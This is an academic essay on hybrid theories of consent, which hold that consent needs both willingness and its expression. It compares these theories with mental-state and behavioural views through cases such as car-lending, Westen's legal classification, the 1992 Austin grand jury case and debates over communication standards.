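# Hybrid Theories of Consent: Requiring Both Willingness and Its Expression

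## What consent does and what it might consist of

On a hybrid theory of consent, a person consents to an act only if they are willing for it to happen and express that willingness through words or conduct. Simpler theories identify consent with either the willingness alone or its expression alone. The choice between these theories matters for any act that wrongs a person unless they agree to it, such as entering their home, performing surgery on them or having sex with them. Most of the literature focuses on sex, medicine and contracts, but Bolinger (2019) argues in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that a good account should also fit small transactions such as swapping seats on a flight.

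### What consent changes

Suppose a man wants to borrow a friend's car for the weekend. Until she agrees, he owes her a duty not to take it. Her consent ends that duty, so he does her no wrong if he then drives the car away. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) begins with nearly the same case, in which a traveller borrows a car to catch a flight, and describes the owner as temporarily waiving a right that the traveller not take it.

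In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, the American jurist Hohfeld (1919) called the absence of a duty a "privilege", so in his terms the owner's consent gives the borrower a privilege of taking the car. He reserved "license" for the facts that create a privilege, and theories of consent differ over what those facts are.

Ferzan (2016), in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, classes the ability to make this change as a normative power, the ability to alter rights and duties at will. Promising and abandoning property are also normative powers. A promise creates a duty for the person who makes it, while consent removes a duty from someone else. Consent is narrower than abandonment. An owner who abandons a car gives up her claim to it against everybody, but one who lends it permits a particular person to do a particular thing. In the example in Manson (2016), *Permissive consent*, the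 owner of a vintage motorbike lets one person ride it, and anyone else who takes it wrongs her.

Consent removes one objection to an act, but others may remain. Renzo notes that borrowing a car with the owner's consent might still be wrong overall if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car that weekend. An act can also be permissible overall without consent. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, observes that a person may take a car without consent to drive a sick child to hospital, even if doing so wrongs the owner. So when theorists ask whether consent has made an act permissible, they usually mean only whether the recipient still owes the consent-giver a duty not to do it.

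Consent can also fail because of the conditions under which someone gives it. An owner who hands over her keys at knifepoint has agreed in some sense, but the robber gains no permission. Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* (2021) separates the question of how informed, free and competent the consent-giver must be from the question of what giving consent requires. The legal scholar Peter Westen builds this distinction into his classification of consent. The three views below are answers to the second question. They are easiest to compare if the owner is a competent adult who knows what she is lending and is under no pressure.

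### Three views of what consent is

The standard division of theories of consent comes from Wertheimer's *The ontology of consent* (2003). On the mental-state view, which he calls subjective, a person consents if and only if they have the relevant attitude toward the act. On the behavioural view, which he calls performative, a person consents if and only if they express consent in an appropriate way. The hybrid view requires both the attitude and its expression.

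Supporters of the mental-state view disagree about which attitude matters. Desire alone is a poor candidate, because the owner may dislike lending her car and decide to lend it anyway, or she may like the idea of her friend having it but not yet have decided to let him. Renzo imagines a device that reliably detects desires. Even if it showed that the owner wanted her friend to use the car, the friend would still have to wait for her decision, because people sometimes refuse to authorise what they want. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, identifies consent with waiving one's objection to the act. Ferzan prefers "willed acquiescence", the thought that "this is okay with me", because people seldom think about their rights as such. The word "willingness" covers both proposals and means accepting, gladly or reluctantly, that the act happen.

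Ferzan and Alexander hold that the decision alone is enough for consent. In Ferzan's example, a woman sees her neighbour crossing her lawn and thinks that she does not mind. On Ferzan's account, he does not wrong her, even if she never tells him. Expression is still useful because people need to know what others have decided, but Alexander treats it only as evidence that consent exists.

Supporters of the behavioural view instead take consent to consist in outward acts, such as speaking, nodding or handing over keys. Wertheimer quotes a Canadian ruling in which the court treated consent as the communication of permission and declined to inquire into the complainant's actual thoughts. Keiser remarks that hardly anyone takes outward behaviour alone to be enough. Most behavioural theorists would say, for example, that someone who signs a form in a language they cannot read has not consented,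 because the signature lacks the necessary intention.

That concession brings the behavioural view close to the hybrid one, and authors draw the line between them in different places. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) describe Dougherty as requiring both an attitude and its communication, which makes him a hybrid theorist in Wertheimer's sense. Renzo places Dougherty under the "behavioural view", which he defines as the view that consenting means forming the right mental state and then communicating it. Bolinger lists Dougherty as a hybrid theorist but calls the division between performative and hybrid accounts tenuous if an intention to communicate permission can serve as the inner attitude. According to *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019), a summary of his handbook chapter, Schnüriger thinks that most hybrid proposals are poorly motivated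 and are really performative theories. Whether he is right depends on which attitude a hybrid theorist requires, since an owner can intend her friend to take her words as permission while inwardly objecting to the loan.

### Where the views disagree

Willingness and expression can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The table uses the more demanding form of the hybrid view, which requires the owner to really accept the loan and not merely intend to say yes.

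| The owner is | What happens | Mental-state view | Behavioural view | Hybrid view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, and expresses it | She is content to lend the car and tells her friend so | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Willing, but does not express it | She has decided that he may take the car but has told nobody | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Unwilling, but expresses willingness | She deliberately says "take it" while inwardly objecting | No consent | Consent | No consent |
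| Unwilling, and expresses nothing | She objects to the loan and has given no sign of agreeing | No consent | No consent | No consent |

All three views give the same answer in the top and bottom rows. They differ only in the two mixed cases, where the owner's attitude and conduct do not match. If W stands for willingness and E for its expression, consent is W on the mental-state view, E on the behavioural view, and both W and E on the hybrid view. A hybrid theorist therefore finds consent only where there is consent on both simpler views, and denies it in the mixed cases, where there is consent on just one.

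Suppose the willing owner has said nothing, and her friend takes the car without knowing of her decision. A mental-state theorist concludes that he did not wrong her, because she had already given up her objection. Behavioural and hybrid theorists reply that she had not yet released him from his duty. The same row of the table covers an owner who is willing but says no. Manson describes a woman who is happy for a suitor to kiss her hand but refuses aloud because a wealthier suitor is watching. The first man kisses it anyway. Manson judges that he wrongs her, and that calling him blameworthy is not enough. This case is harder for the mental-state view than silence is, because the man has overridden a refusal.

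It is not always obvious whether someone has expressed their willingness. Manson imagines an owner who leaves someone a note inviting them to ride her motorbike, but they never read it. Manson thinks she has still consented, because she acted with the aim of having her permission recognised. A theorist who thinks the message must reach the other person would say that she was willing but did not express it.

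An owner might instead express a willingness that she lacks. In Bolinger's version, she tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow the car for the weekend and mentions where the key is, but she is not really thinking about it and does not mean to give permission. The flatmate then uses the car. Bolinger thinks it would be out of place for the owner to complain that the flatmate took it without her consent. Most behavioural theorists would not go this far, since the owner had no intention to consent.

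In Manson's example, a woman deliberately pretends to consent. She believes that her newly bought motorbike does not work, and to please her boss she tells the boss to come round and ride it. The bike works, and the boss rides off. Manson finds it hard to see how the boss wrongs her, since she freely set out to make the boss think she agreed. A defender of the mental-state view can agree that the boss does not wrong her by saying that she did consent in her mind, on the condition that the bike was working. Manson answers by changing the story so that the woman has disabled the bike herself, which makes it odd to say she had any thought about what may happen if it works.

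A hybrid theorist agrees with the behavioural view about the silent owner and with the mental-state view about the insincere one. So someone who shares Manson's reaction to the motorbike has a reason to reject both the mental-state view and the demanding form of the hybrid view. But it is unclear how much such reactions can settle. Bolinger calls intuitions about these cases murky and suspects that they often follow a person's prior theory. Renzo reports that readers have responded differently to cases chosen to support one side. Both turn instead to what consent is for.

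### Consent and reasonable belief

Some disagreement about the mixed cases may come from confusing whether the owner consented with whether her friend had good reason to think she did. Ferzan distinguishes wrongdoing from culpability. A driver who accidentally runs someone over may do wrong without being culpable. A gunman who shoots a corpse, believing the person is alive, is culpable although he has killed nobody, and a court may convict him of attempted murder.

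Mental-state theorists use this distinction to soften their verdicts. The man who takes the car without knowing that the owner has silently agreed does not wrong her, but he deserves blame because he had no reason to think he had permission. If she tells him to take it while inwardly objecting, he wrongs her but does not deserve blame. Manson, on the other side of the debate, similarly says that a rider who takes the motorbike without reading the owner's note is blameworthy but does not wrong her.

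Reasonable belief is also different from expression. In a case of Bolinger's, a nurse gives a doctor a surgical consent form with what looks like the patient's signature and says that he saw the patient sign. But there has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed. The doctor has excellent grounds for going ahead, yet there is no consent on any of the three views, because willingness and expression are both missing. Bolinger concludes that the doctor would be blameless in operating but would still wrong the patient, who could claim compensation.

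Once blame is considered separately, the rival views differ less in practice. Schnüriger points out that on either of the simpler views, a man who acts without any sign of consent can be criticised, whether for violating consent or for being careless about it. The remaining dispute still matters. If the friend has wronged the owner, he may owe her compensation even if his mistake was honest, and other people have some reason to help her get the car back. In criminal law, the dispute can affect which offence a defendant has committed. If a person goes ahead believing that there is no consent, when the other is in fact willing, Ferzan would charge them with an attempt rather than the completed crime.

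The distinction also affects what we can conclude about consent from a legal rule. Ferzan allows that lawmakers might require an outward expression as a safeguard even if consent is a mental act, much as they use an age limit as a stand-in for capacity. A good argument for requiring both willingness and expression in some setting would then support a cautious rule, but the mental-state view of consent could still be correct. Similarly, a software system that acts on a person's behalf has only messages, settings and other records to go on, so a standard for it must specify what evidence of willingness is enough, whatever consent turns out to be.

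We can isolate the disagreement by removing the uncertainty. Renzo imagines a second device, which lights up whenever the owner gives up her claim that her friend not take the car. Everyone is connected to such devices whether they like it or not, so the light is a sign of her decision and not a message from her. Renzo cannot see why it would be wrong for the friend to take the car once the light comes on. Someone who agrees has reason to think that expression matters because it is a way of informing others. A hybrid theorist has to say that the friend still lacks the owner's consent, and must explain why her telling him has value even when he does not need to be told.

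## Westen's classification of consent

According to the legal scholar Peter Westen, many disputes about consent arise because people use the word with several meanings. *The Logic of Consent* (Westen 2004) classifies these meanings, and his article *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* gives a shorter version of the classification. Both works are about consent as a defence to a criminal charge. Westen thinks that, in the broadest sense, to consent to an act is to acquiesce in it in some way. He draws three contrasts between ways of acquiescing.

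### Factual and legal consent

A person factually consents to an act if they actually choose it, in mind or in expression, whether or not the choice gives the other person a defence. Legal consent is whatever a jurisdiction accepts as a defence.

Westen recognises three forms of factual consent. A person may desire the act unconditionally, prefer it under the circumstances as they believe them to be, or be indifferent enough to let others decide whether it happens. An owner factually consents to lending her car if she is delighted to lend it, if she would rather keep it but does not want her friend to miss his flight, or if she has two cars and does not care whether he takes one. She also factually consents if she hands her keys to a robber because she would rather lose the car than be stabbed.

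In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of Westen's book, Hurd (2005) quotes him as saying that people can choose an act in this sense even if they have no control over whether it happens. But they must understand what the act is. A patient who agrees to a medical examination does not factually consent to sexual contact that the doctor passes off as part of it.

Westen thinks it is a mistake to ask what someone who gives in to pressure really wants. They want to go ahead, because they prefer it to the alternative, but they also do not want to, because they would refuse without the pressure. Whether their choice should count as a defence therefore depends on which kinds of pressure the jurisdiction treats as wrongful. Westen writes that all jurisdictions prohibit obtaining sex by threatening death, serious injury or extreme pain. None makes it a crime to obtain sex by threatening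 to stop inviting someone to social events. Between these extremes, legislators draw the line in different places.

### Attitudinal and expressive consent

Westen's second contrast is between attitudinal consent, which is choosing an act in one's mind, and expressive consent, which is showing that choice in words or conduct. The two correspond to willingness and its expression. He cites Canadian law as an example of an attitudinal definition, and a Minnesota statute that required "words or overt actions" indicating agreement as an example of an expressive one. If a woman is willing and freely says so, courts in both places will find that she consented, but the Canadian court will be referring to her state of mind and the Minnesota court to what she said.

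A single event can therefore be an instance of both kinds of consent, but Westen treats attitude and expression as alternatives when he discusses how the law should define consent. One chapter of his book is titled "Prescriptive consent: an attitude or an expression?" A legislature could also require both, as a hybrid theorist would recommend, but Westen's scheme has no separate category for that.

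### Actual and imputed consent

Actual consent is a real choice, in mind or in expression. Imputed consent is a legal fiction. The person did not choose the act, but courts treat them as if they had done so while competent, informed and free. One of Westen's examples is the marital exemption in rape law, which treated a woman who married as having agreed to future sex with her husband. The exemption still existed in some jurisdictions when he wrote. Another is a rule that a woman who freely begins intercourse continues to consent until it ends, even if she clearly changes her mind partway through.

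Imputed consent is not always so objectionable. Hurd describes three kinds that Westen distinguishes in the book:

- Constructive consent extends a person's agreement to things that normally come with what they agreed to. An amateur hockey player who enters the rink constructively consents to common fouls, even if he has never thought about them.
- Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to if they had been able to decide. Courts may apply it when doctors give a blood transfusion to an unconscious accident victim.
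- "Informed consent", which Westen uses in an unusual sense, extends a person's acceptance of a risk to the harm itself. If a patient knowingly accepts a small risk that laser surgery will blind her, and it does so despite the surgeon's care, the law regards her as having consented to the blindness.

Hurd objects to the last category. She thinks accepting a risk is related to consent but raises moral and legal problems of its own, which the label hides.

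Where consent is merely imputed, the person has neither chosen the act nor expressed a choice, so a hybrid theorist will say there was no consent. The theorist can still think the doctors were right to give the transfusion, but must justify it on other grounds, such as the patient's interests.

### Combining the three contrasts

Westen divides legal consent into imputed consent and prescriptive consent, which is actual acquiescence under the conditions of competence, knowledge and freedom that the law requires. Since acquiescence can be attitudinal or expressive, his scheme has five categories.

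| Category | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual attitudinal | The person accepts the act in their mind | The owner decides that her friend may take the car |
| Factual expressive | The person expresses acceptance | The owner says "take it" |
| Prescriptive attitudinal | The person accepts the act in their mind and is competent, informed and free enough | The owner decides that he may take the car, and she is sober, knows where he is going and is under no threat |
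| Prescriptive expressive | The person expresses acceptance and appears competent, informed and free enough | The owner says "take it", and seems sober, informed and under no threat |
| Imputed | The person makes no actual choice, but a court treats them as if they had | The owner is unconscious, and a friend uses her car to drive her to hospital |

The two prescriptive categories also differ in the conditions they require. In the definitions Hurd quotes, an attitude has legal effect only if the person really is competent, informed and free, whereas an expression requires only that the person appear to be. If the owner is secretly under threat when she cheerfully says "take it", she may give prescriptive expressive consent without giving prescriptive attitudinal consent.

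Kenneth Simons, who wrote about criminal law in *The Conceptual Structure of Consent in Criminal Law* (2006), makes a similar diagnosis of tort law. In an abstract on LexBlog (2026), he argues that controversies about consent arise partly because people overlook the distinct categories of consent that prevent liability. The title of his draft *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* lists three such categories. The third, hypothetical consent, is also one of Westen's kinds of imputed consent.

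### The Texas grand jury case

Westen's main example of the confusion between factual and legal consent is a case from Austin, Texas. In 1992 a man with a knife broke into a woman's apartment and made clear that he intended to rape her. She was afraid that he would stab her if she resisted and that he might infect her with HIV, so she agreed to submit if he used a condom. A grand jury refused to indict him for rape. It gave no explanation, but according to Hurd, an unnamed participant later said that several members thought the apparent bargain amounted to consent. After a public outcry, the refusal was reversed, and newspapers reported an indictment before the end of October.

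Under Westen's scheme, the woman gave factual consent in both mind and word. She would rather submit than be stabbed, and she told the man that she would submit. But she did not give prescriptive consent, because no jurisdiction accepts consent given under such a threat. No legal rule imputed consent to her either, so the man had no defence of consent.

Westen suspects that the prosecutor asked about consent in the legal sense and the grand jurors answered in the factual sense. The discussion was private, so this is conjecture. He thinks the jurors were more likely to be confused than perverse, noting that Austin had one of the country's most sophisticated sexual assault programmes and that the district attorney later described the jurors as "a pretty good group".

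The legal scholar Robin West instead took the case to show that a defence of consent can excuse a man who frightens his victim into agreeing. Westen replies that West makes the same mistake as the grand jury. When legislators define rape simply as sex without consent, they mean consent in the legal sense. Otherwise, a man who beat a woman until she gave in would have committed no sexual offence.

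The woman in this case acquiesced in her mind and expressed it, so a hybrid theory that required only those two things would have supported the grand jury's decision. Like the simpler theories, a hybrid theory also has to require that the acquiescence be free.

### The Canadian and English statutes

Two statutes from the 1970s show how legislators can use "consent" differently and still prohibit the same conduct. Under the Canadian Criminal Code of 1970, a man committed rape if he had intercourse with a woman who was not his wife without her consent. He also committed rape if she consented but he had extorted her consent by threats or fear of bodily harm, or obtained it by impersonating her husband or lying about the nature of the act. Under the shorter English statute of 1976, a man committed rape if he had unlawful intercourse with a woman who did not consent to it at the time.

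According to Westen, both statutes used "consent" to refer to an actual choice that the woman made in her mind, but the Canadian statute used the word factually and the English one prescriptively. If a man obtained a woman's agreement at knifepoint, a Canadian court could say that she consented but that he had extorted her consent. An English court would say that she did not consent. Both would regard him as guilty of rape. If she had agreed freely, the English court could simply say that she consented, while the Canadian court would have to add that her consent was valid.

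In the later article *How to Think (Like a Lawyer) About Rape*, Ferzan and Westen (2017) still maintain that the choice of wording does not affect what legislators can prohibit, but they prefer the Canadian approach because it separates two questions. To make the terms clearer, they use "assent" for factual acquiescence and keep "consent" for legally sufficient assent.

A court should first ask whether the person assented, which is largely a question of fact. If they did, it should ask whether they had enough capacity, knowledge and freedom. An unconscious person cannot assent, so a court can find that there was no consent without deciding how much capacity the law demands. A case is harder to judge if someone was very drunk but aware of what was happening and went along with it, because the court has to decide how much drunkenness should invalidate assent, and reasonable people may disagree.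 Ferzan and Westen stress that this distinction does not make rape without assent worse than rape with invalid assent. A victim who submits at gunpoint, for example, may also suffer the trauma of fearing for her life.

### Why prescriptive consent is not hybrid consent

Prescriptive consent requires competence, knowledge and freedom in addition to factual consent. It is not a hybrid, because it doesn't require both an attitude and its expression. An owner who silently decides to lend her car can give prescriptive attitudinal consent without expressing anything. In a jurisdiction that defines consent expressively, an owner's words can amount to prescriptive consent even if she inwardly objects.

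Whether consent is an attitude, an expression or both is a separate question. A hybrid theorist must still say whether the conditions apply to the attitude, the expression or both.

Suppose the owner's brother threatens to beat her unless she lends the car to his colleague, who knows nothing about the threat. She gives in and cheerfully tells the colleague to take the car. She has accepted lending it only because of the threat, but she appears to be acting freely. She has consented if the conditions apply only to her expression and require only the appearance of freedom, but not if they apply to her attitude.

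Now suppose there is no threat and she freely decides to lend the car, but she pretends to be terrified of the colleague while handing over the keys. This time her attitude meets the conditions, but her expression does not. A hybrid theorist who applies the conditions only to the attitude will say she has consented, while one who applies them to the expression will say she has not. Westen uses two criminal cases with much the same structure to compare attitudinal and expressive definitions.

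Applying the conditions to both elements rules out consent in both stories. It also lets a hybrid theorist use both of Westen's standards, requiring real freedom for the attitude and apparent freedom for the expression. The colleague in the first story would then lack the owner's consent, but he could still say that he had no way of knowing about the threat.

### Attitude or expression as a policy choice

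Westen, who was not a hybrid theorist, argued in his 2004 article that whether consent is an attitude or an expression is a policy choice for each jurisdiction, and that scholars were wrong to look for a single correct answer. In his view, lawmakers should define consent as an attitude if they want punishment to reflect the harm that results from a crime, and as an expression if they want it to reflect only the offender's blameworthiness.

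He also thought that this choice matters less than scholars suppose, at least in cases of forcible sex. Under an attitudinal definition, a man who could not have known that his partner was unwilling seems guilty of rape, but he can defend himself by showing that he lacked mens rea. A man who wrongly believes that his partner is unwilling and goes ahead anyway seems not guilty, but prosecutors can charge him with attempted rape. The main difference is that an attitudinal definition lets courts distinguish attempted from completed rape by whether the victim was actually unwilling.

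Keiser argues that mental states and behaviour can each serve as consent in different contexts, and she sees a similar idea in Westen. But she points out that he was writing about legal consent, while her claim is about morality. Someone could agree with Westen that lawmakers may choose either definition and still think that only one of them describes what makes an act morally permissible.

### Hurd's objections

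Heidi Hurd is a mental-state theorist, and her review is largely favourable. She agrees with the book that courts confuse factual with legal consent and therefore punish innocent people and acquit guilty ones. She also agrees that an attitude of acquiescence is the core of consent. She objects mainly to calling coerced acquiescence "consent" and to treating expression as a serious rival to attitude.

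Westen had defended the idea of factual consent by comparing two women, one who fights until an attacker overpowers her and one who gives in to his threats. Both are victims of rape, but only the second has made a choice. Hurd replies that this difference has no moral importance today, though it might have seemed important when people valued a woman's virtue above her life. She would call the second woman's choice "acquiescence" and reserve "consent" for choices that give the other person a right to act. She allows that the disagreement may be largely semantic, but thinks the Texas case is a good reason to change the terminology.

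Ferzan and Westen's later use of "assent" deals with much of this worry. They also give the distinction a purpose that does not depend on ranking victims, since a court can use it to decide whether it needs to consider the difficult questions about freedom and capacity.

Hurd's second objection also applies to hybrid theories. She first argues that expression is not sufficient for consent. A person with Tourette's syndrome might say "yes" involuntarily, and a woman in a vaccination queue might hold out her arm because she expects someone to stamp it. Hybrid theorists can agree, since neither person is willing. But Hurd also argues that expression is not necessary. Someone who can neither speak nor move still has a will, and Hurd thinks it would be cruel to say that they cannot consent to another person's touch by welcoming it. She would blame anyone who touched them without evidence that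 they were willing, but, like Ferzan, she separates blame from consent.

A hybrid theorist could say that the person has not consented and that the touch, if permissible, must have some other justification. This is awkward if the person has decided to allow it. But it is hard to see how anyone else could responsibly act on a decision they have no way of discovering.

Hurd suggests that people who insist on expression are really proposing a legal rule, because they worry about acquitting culpable defendants and convicting innocent ones. She thinks the law can address these concerns with attempt charges and excuses. Since Westen considered attitude the core conception of consent, she was surprised that he did not also reject the expressive theory as confused.

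### Westen's later view

Westen took a clearer position in 2016, in a reply to Dougherty written with Larry Alexander and Hurd. All three defend the mental-state view, though they differ slightly about which attitude constitutes consent. The reply is consistent with Westen's 2004 article, which was about how the law should define a defence, but it commits him to an answer about morality that he had not given there.

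Part of Alexander, Hurd and Westen's reply to Dougherty challenges the idea that the law should require both an attitude and its communication. Dougherty reconstructs their argument in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (2019). It compares a man who correctly believes that his partner is willing but knows that she has not communicated her willingness with a man who knows that his partner is unwilling. If consent requires both elements, each man knowingly acts without consent. Alexander, Hurd and Westen conclude that Dougherty must regard the two men as equally culpable, which seems wrong.

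Dougherty answers that two acts can both be impermissible without being equally bad. Stealing a pear, for example, is less serious than murder. Legislators could punish sex against someone's will more severely than sex without communicated consent, or make only the first a crime. This seems a good answer to the charge of equal culpability, but it leaves open the two sides' original disagreement about whether the first man has done anything wrong.

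In their reply, Alexander, Hurd and Westen also use an example about a party to argue against requiring communication. Jane wants Jim to come and asks Ken to invite him, but Ken tells Jim that he is not welcome. Jim comes anyway. Dougherty points out that Jane did express her decision, to Ken, and that he requires communication to the recipient only when the stakes are high. The example is a bigger problem for stricter hybrid theorists, who think the decision must always be communicated to the recipient.

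By 2017 Westen had taken a side on what consent fundamentally is, though he still thought that lawmakers might have good reason to define it differently. In their joint article, he and Ferzan, who had reviewed his book in *Clarifying Consent* (2006), say that some version of the internal-choice view better captures the harm of rape. They think that a woman who feigns willingness out of fear suffers that harm even if the man has no reason to know she is unwilling. Like Ferzan in her earlier article, they allow that lawmakers may still require an expression of willingness as a safeguard. They compare this with the American rule that police must tell suspects their rights before questioning them in custody, even if the suspects already know them.

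Westen and Ferzan disagree about how much the definition of consent should affect punishment. An attitudinal definition can make a man's crime an attempt rather than a completed offence. Ferzan thinks attempts deserve the same punishment as completed crimes. Westen thinks a lighter sentence can be justified when no harm results, because people are rightly relieved.

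## What exactly a hybrid theory requires

Wertheimer's definition of the hybrid view leaves open which mental state and which outward sign consent requires, and how the two must be connected. A fuller definition therefore has three parts. A consents to B's doing X if and only if:

1. A has attitude W toward X,
2. A performs expression E, and
3. E stands in the right relation to W.

Here A is the consent-giver, B is the recipient and X is the act, such as taking A's car. Westen's conditions of competence, knowledge and freedom apply in addition to these three.

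### The inner attitude

Hurd proposed that A must intend X to happen. In *Permissive consent*, Manson argues that this is too demanding, for two reasons. People often consent reluctantly, because every alternative is worse. And one person cannot, strictly speaking, intend another person's action, although she can hope for it.

Acquiescence requires only that A accept X. Keiser illustrates this kind of attitude with a deliberately simple theory, on which A consents in her mind if she is not opposed to X. A then consents to any act above a certain threshold in her preferences, including acts to which she is indifferent. Keiser admits that this may be too simple, because people can prefer things without consenting to them, or consent to things without preferring them. So acquiescence has to be a decision to go along with X, whatever A would prefer.

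On Alexander's proposal, A consents by waiving her claim that B not do X. Manson notes that waiving is something a person does, so a feeling of willingness that merely comes over A is not enough. A also need not care whether B uses the permission. Renzo observes that someone who wants to strengthen a friendship might let the friend use their car without caring whether the friend drives it.

A can acquiesce without intending to waive a right when she is wrong about what rights she has. In *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (2022), Ichikawa retells an example from Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021). A wife wrongly believes that her wedding vows permanently gave up her right to refuse sex. If she later invites her husband to have sex, she is willing, but she cannot be trying to waive a right she thinks she no longer has. Dougherty concludes that consent does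 not require an intention to release anyone from a duty. A hybrid theorist who agrees should require acquiescence rather than waiver.

The least demanding candidate is A's intention that B take her words as permission, whatever she thinks of X. An owner can have this intention even if she says "take it" with regret or is lying about her willingness.

### Minimal and full hybrids

On a minimal hybrid theory, A consents to X if she intentionally expresses permission for it. On a full hybrid theory, she must also be willing for X to happen. If both theories use the same standard of expression, anyone who consents on the full hybrid also consents on the minimal one. The reverse is false, because A can intentionally express permission for X without being willing for it to happen.

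The minimal hybrid fits the three-part definition only loosely. The attitude it requires is the intention behind the expression, so W is not really an attitude toward X, and the connection between W and E needs no separate explanation. On a full hybrid, A's willingness may come long before her words and may exist without them, so the theorist has to explain what connects the two.

Minimal hybrid theorists can also disagree about what makes an expression intentional. Someone who nods along to music moves her head on purpose, but she does not intentionally express consent. These theorists could require A to knowingly give a sign that means permission, or to give it so that B will believe he has permission.

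Another of Dougherty's examples in Ichikawa's review separates these two requirements. A stranger in a bar asks to try on someone's hat. The owner wants to look generous in front of a date and says, "Sure! Help yourself." But the owner, who has the delusion that thoughts can travel telepathically, silently tells the stranger to leave the hat alone. Dougherty thinks the owner has consented without intending to communicate permission. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, finds such examples too strange to produce clear intuitions. She adds that an opponent could say the owner didn't consent and the stranger was merely blameless.

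### What counts as expression

An owner who emails her permission has tried to tell her friend, but he may not have read the email. In *Wrongs and Crimes* (2016), the legal philosopher Victor Tadros distinguished three standards that a theory of consent might use:

- **Attempt:** A must try to communicate permission to B.
- **Evidence:** A's public conduct must give B sufficient evidence that she intends to release him from his duty.
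- **Understanding:** A must try to communicate permission, and B must realise that she is doing so. Philosophers often call this "uptake".

Tadros tentatively favours the attempt standard. He accepts that a person who believes in telepathy could consent by trying to send a thought, without any outward sign. Dougherty therefore classifies Tadros's theory as a mental-state view, while Renzo treats it as a weak behavioural view. A hybrid theorist who wants to require actual words or conduct would have to add that the attempt must be outwardly visible.

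Tadros mainly argues against the understanding standard. He imagines a man who asks to borrow another man's shirt and hears only a mumble in reply. Tadros thinks the man who asked should be unsure whether he has consent. If consent required understanding, he could be certain that he did not have it. Dougherty replies that supporters of the understanding standard will accept that he can be certain of this, and will say he is unsure only whether the owner tried to consent. The example is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already agree with Tadros.

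Tadros also describes a case in which Bill asks Sally on Monday if he can borrow her car on Wednesday. She emails her permission on Tuesday, but he does not read the email until Thursday. Tadros thinks she consented on Tuesday, whereas the understanding standard seems to imply that her consent came too late.

Dougherty answers by borrowing an account of promises from the philosopher Hallie Liberto. In Liberto's view, a promise sent by letter binds the sender from the moment of posting, as long as the recipient eventually reads it. If the sender intercepts the letter, the promise never bound them. Similarly, Bill's reading the email on Thursday could make it true that he had permission on Wednesday. This protects the understanding standard from the example, but it oddly implies that if Bill took the car on Wednesday, whether he wronged Sally would depend on whether he later opened his email.

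A better argument for the attempt standard is that if the power to consent is valuable because it lets people control what others owe them, it should not fail because of bad luck. Renzo mentions a distracted listener and an email that ends up in a spam folder. Dougherty accepts this disadvantage of the understanding standard, which can prevent people from consenting when they are trying to, though it never makes them consent when they are not. Dougherty suspects that such failures matter little in practice because people can usually make themselves understood with a bit more effort, but admits having no argument that the rarity of these failures is relevant.

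Tadros argues against the evidence standard by imagining a woman who agrees to sex in a language that she wrongly thinks the man understands. He does not realise that she has agreed, so nothing happens. Tadros finds it very counterintuitive to deny that she consented, and thinks both of them have an interest in her having done so. Dougherty objects that they could have something to value even if she did not consent, such as the fact that she wanted him or that she tried to give permission.

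The arguments so far concern how far communication must succeed. Tadros also has to explain why A must try to communicate at all. He argues that duties restrict what people may consider doing, so A can release B from a duty only by trying to affect B's reasoning, and she knows she cannot do this without communicating.

Renzo offers a counterexample in which a parent sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent cannot contact him, but waives any claim to the money so that he will not become a thief. Renzo thinks this is consent, though he allows that some readers may see it as forgiveness. Dougherty objects that if the point is that people should be able to discover their duties, this supports the understanding standard better than the attempt standard. Tadros needs a reason to require an attempt that is not also a reason to require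 success. Perhaps the best one available is that trying to tell someone is the last step that is up to the consent-giver.

Dougherty's 2021 book does not require B to understand, but it holds that evidence determines what A's consent covers. Ichikawa objects with an example in which a neighbour asks to have a few friends over in someone's back yard. The owner nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out her words and she hurries away. On Dougherty's principle, her consent does not cover the gathering, because the neighbour lacks sufficient evidence that she meant to allow it. Ichikawa thinks that she did consent and that the neighbour has a duty to check. Ichikawa's description seems more natural, and it suggests that a hybrid theorist should require A to express permission and treat B's evidence as relevant to whether B may rely on that permission.

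Understanding an offer is also different from accepting it. In an example from *The Value of Uptake* (Räty 2024), Robbie gives Fernanda a key to his apartment and tells her to come and go as she pleases. They have been dating for a few months, and she may not want the more serious relationship that the key suggests. Räty argues that if a permission would change the relationship between two people, it takes effect only if the recipient accepts it. Just knowing about the offer would not give Fernanda a say. Räty leaves open whether she must express acceptance or only not refuse. A hybrid theorist who agrees would have to add a condition about B to the three conditions about A.

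### Connecting attitude and expression

Suppose an owner has silently decided to lend her car. While rehearsing a play, she says the line "take my car" just as her friend walks in and asks for it. If consent required only willingness and suitable words, she would have consented. But she has not told her friend anything, since she was reciting a line that matched her decision only by coincidence.

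A full hybrid theorist does better to require that A intend her words as permission for the act she accepts than to require only that they be true. Keiser defines behavioural consent as an action that signals to B that A consents in her mind, and notes that such a signal can be false. Requiring it to be true would not exclude the line from the play, which would be true by luck. The person and the act that A permits must also be the ones she accepts. If she is willing for one friend to take the car on Saturday, she does not consent by telling another that he may have it on Sunday.

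A full hybrid theory requires both willingness toward X and an intentional expression of permission for X, but A's willingness need not be her reason for expressing permission. An owner might say "take it" only to impress a bystander, although she does not mind the item being taken. Manson points out that people may consent on a whim or for selfish reasons, so the owner's motive should not prevent her from consenting.

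### Which theories are hybrid

Most behavioural theorists require some intention behind the outward act, and Renzo includes a mental state in his definition of the behavioural view. Dougherty requires an intention because people could otherwise consent unintentionally. Many theories called "behavioural" are therefore hybrids of some kind, and most seem to be minimal ones.

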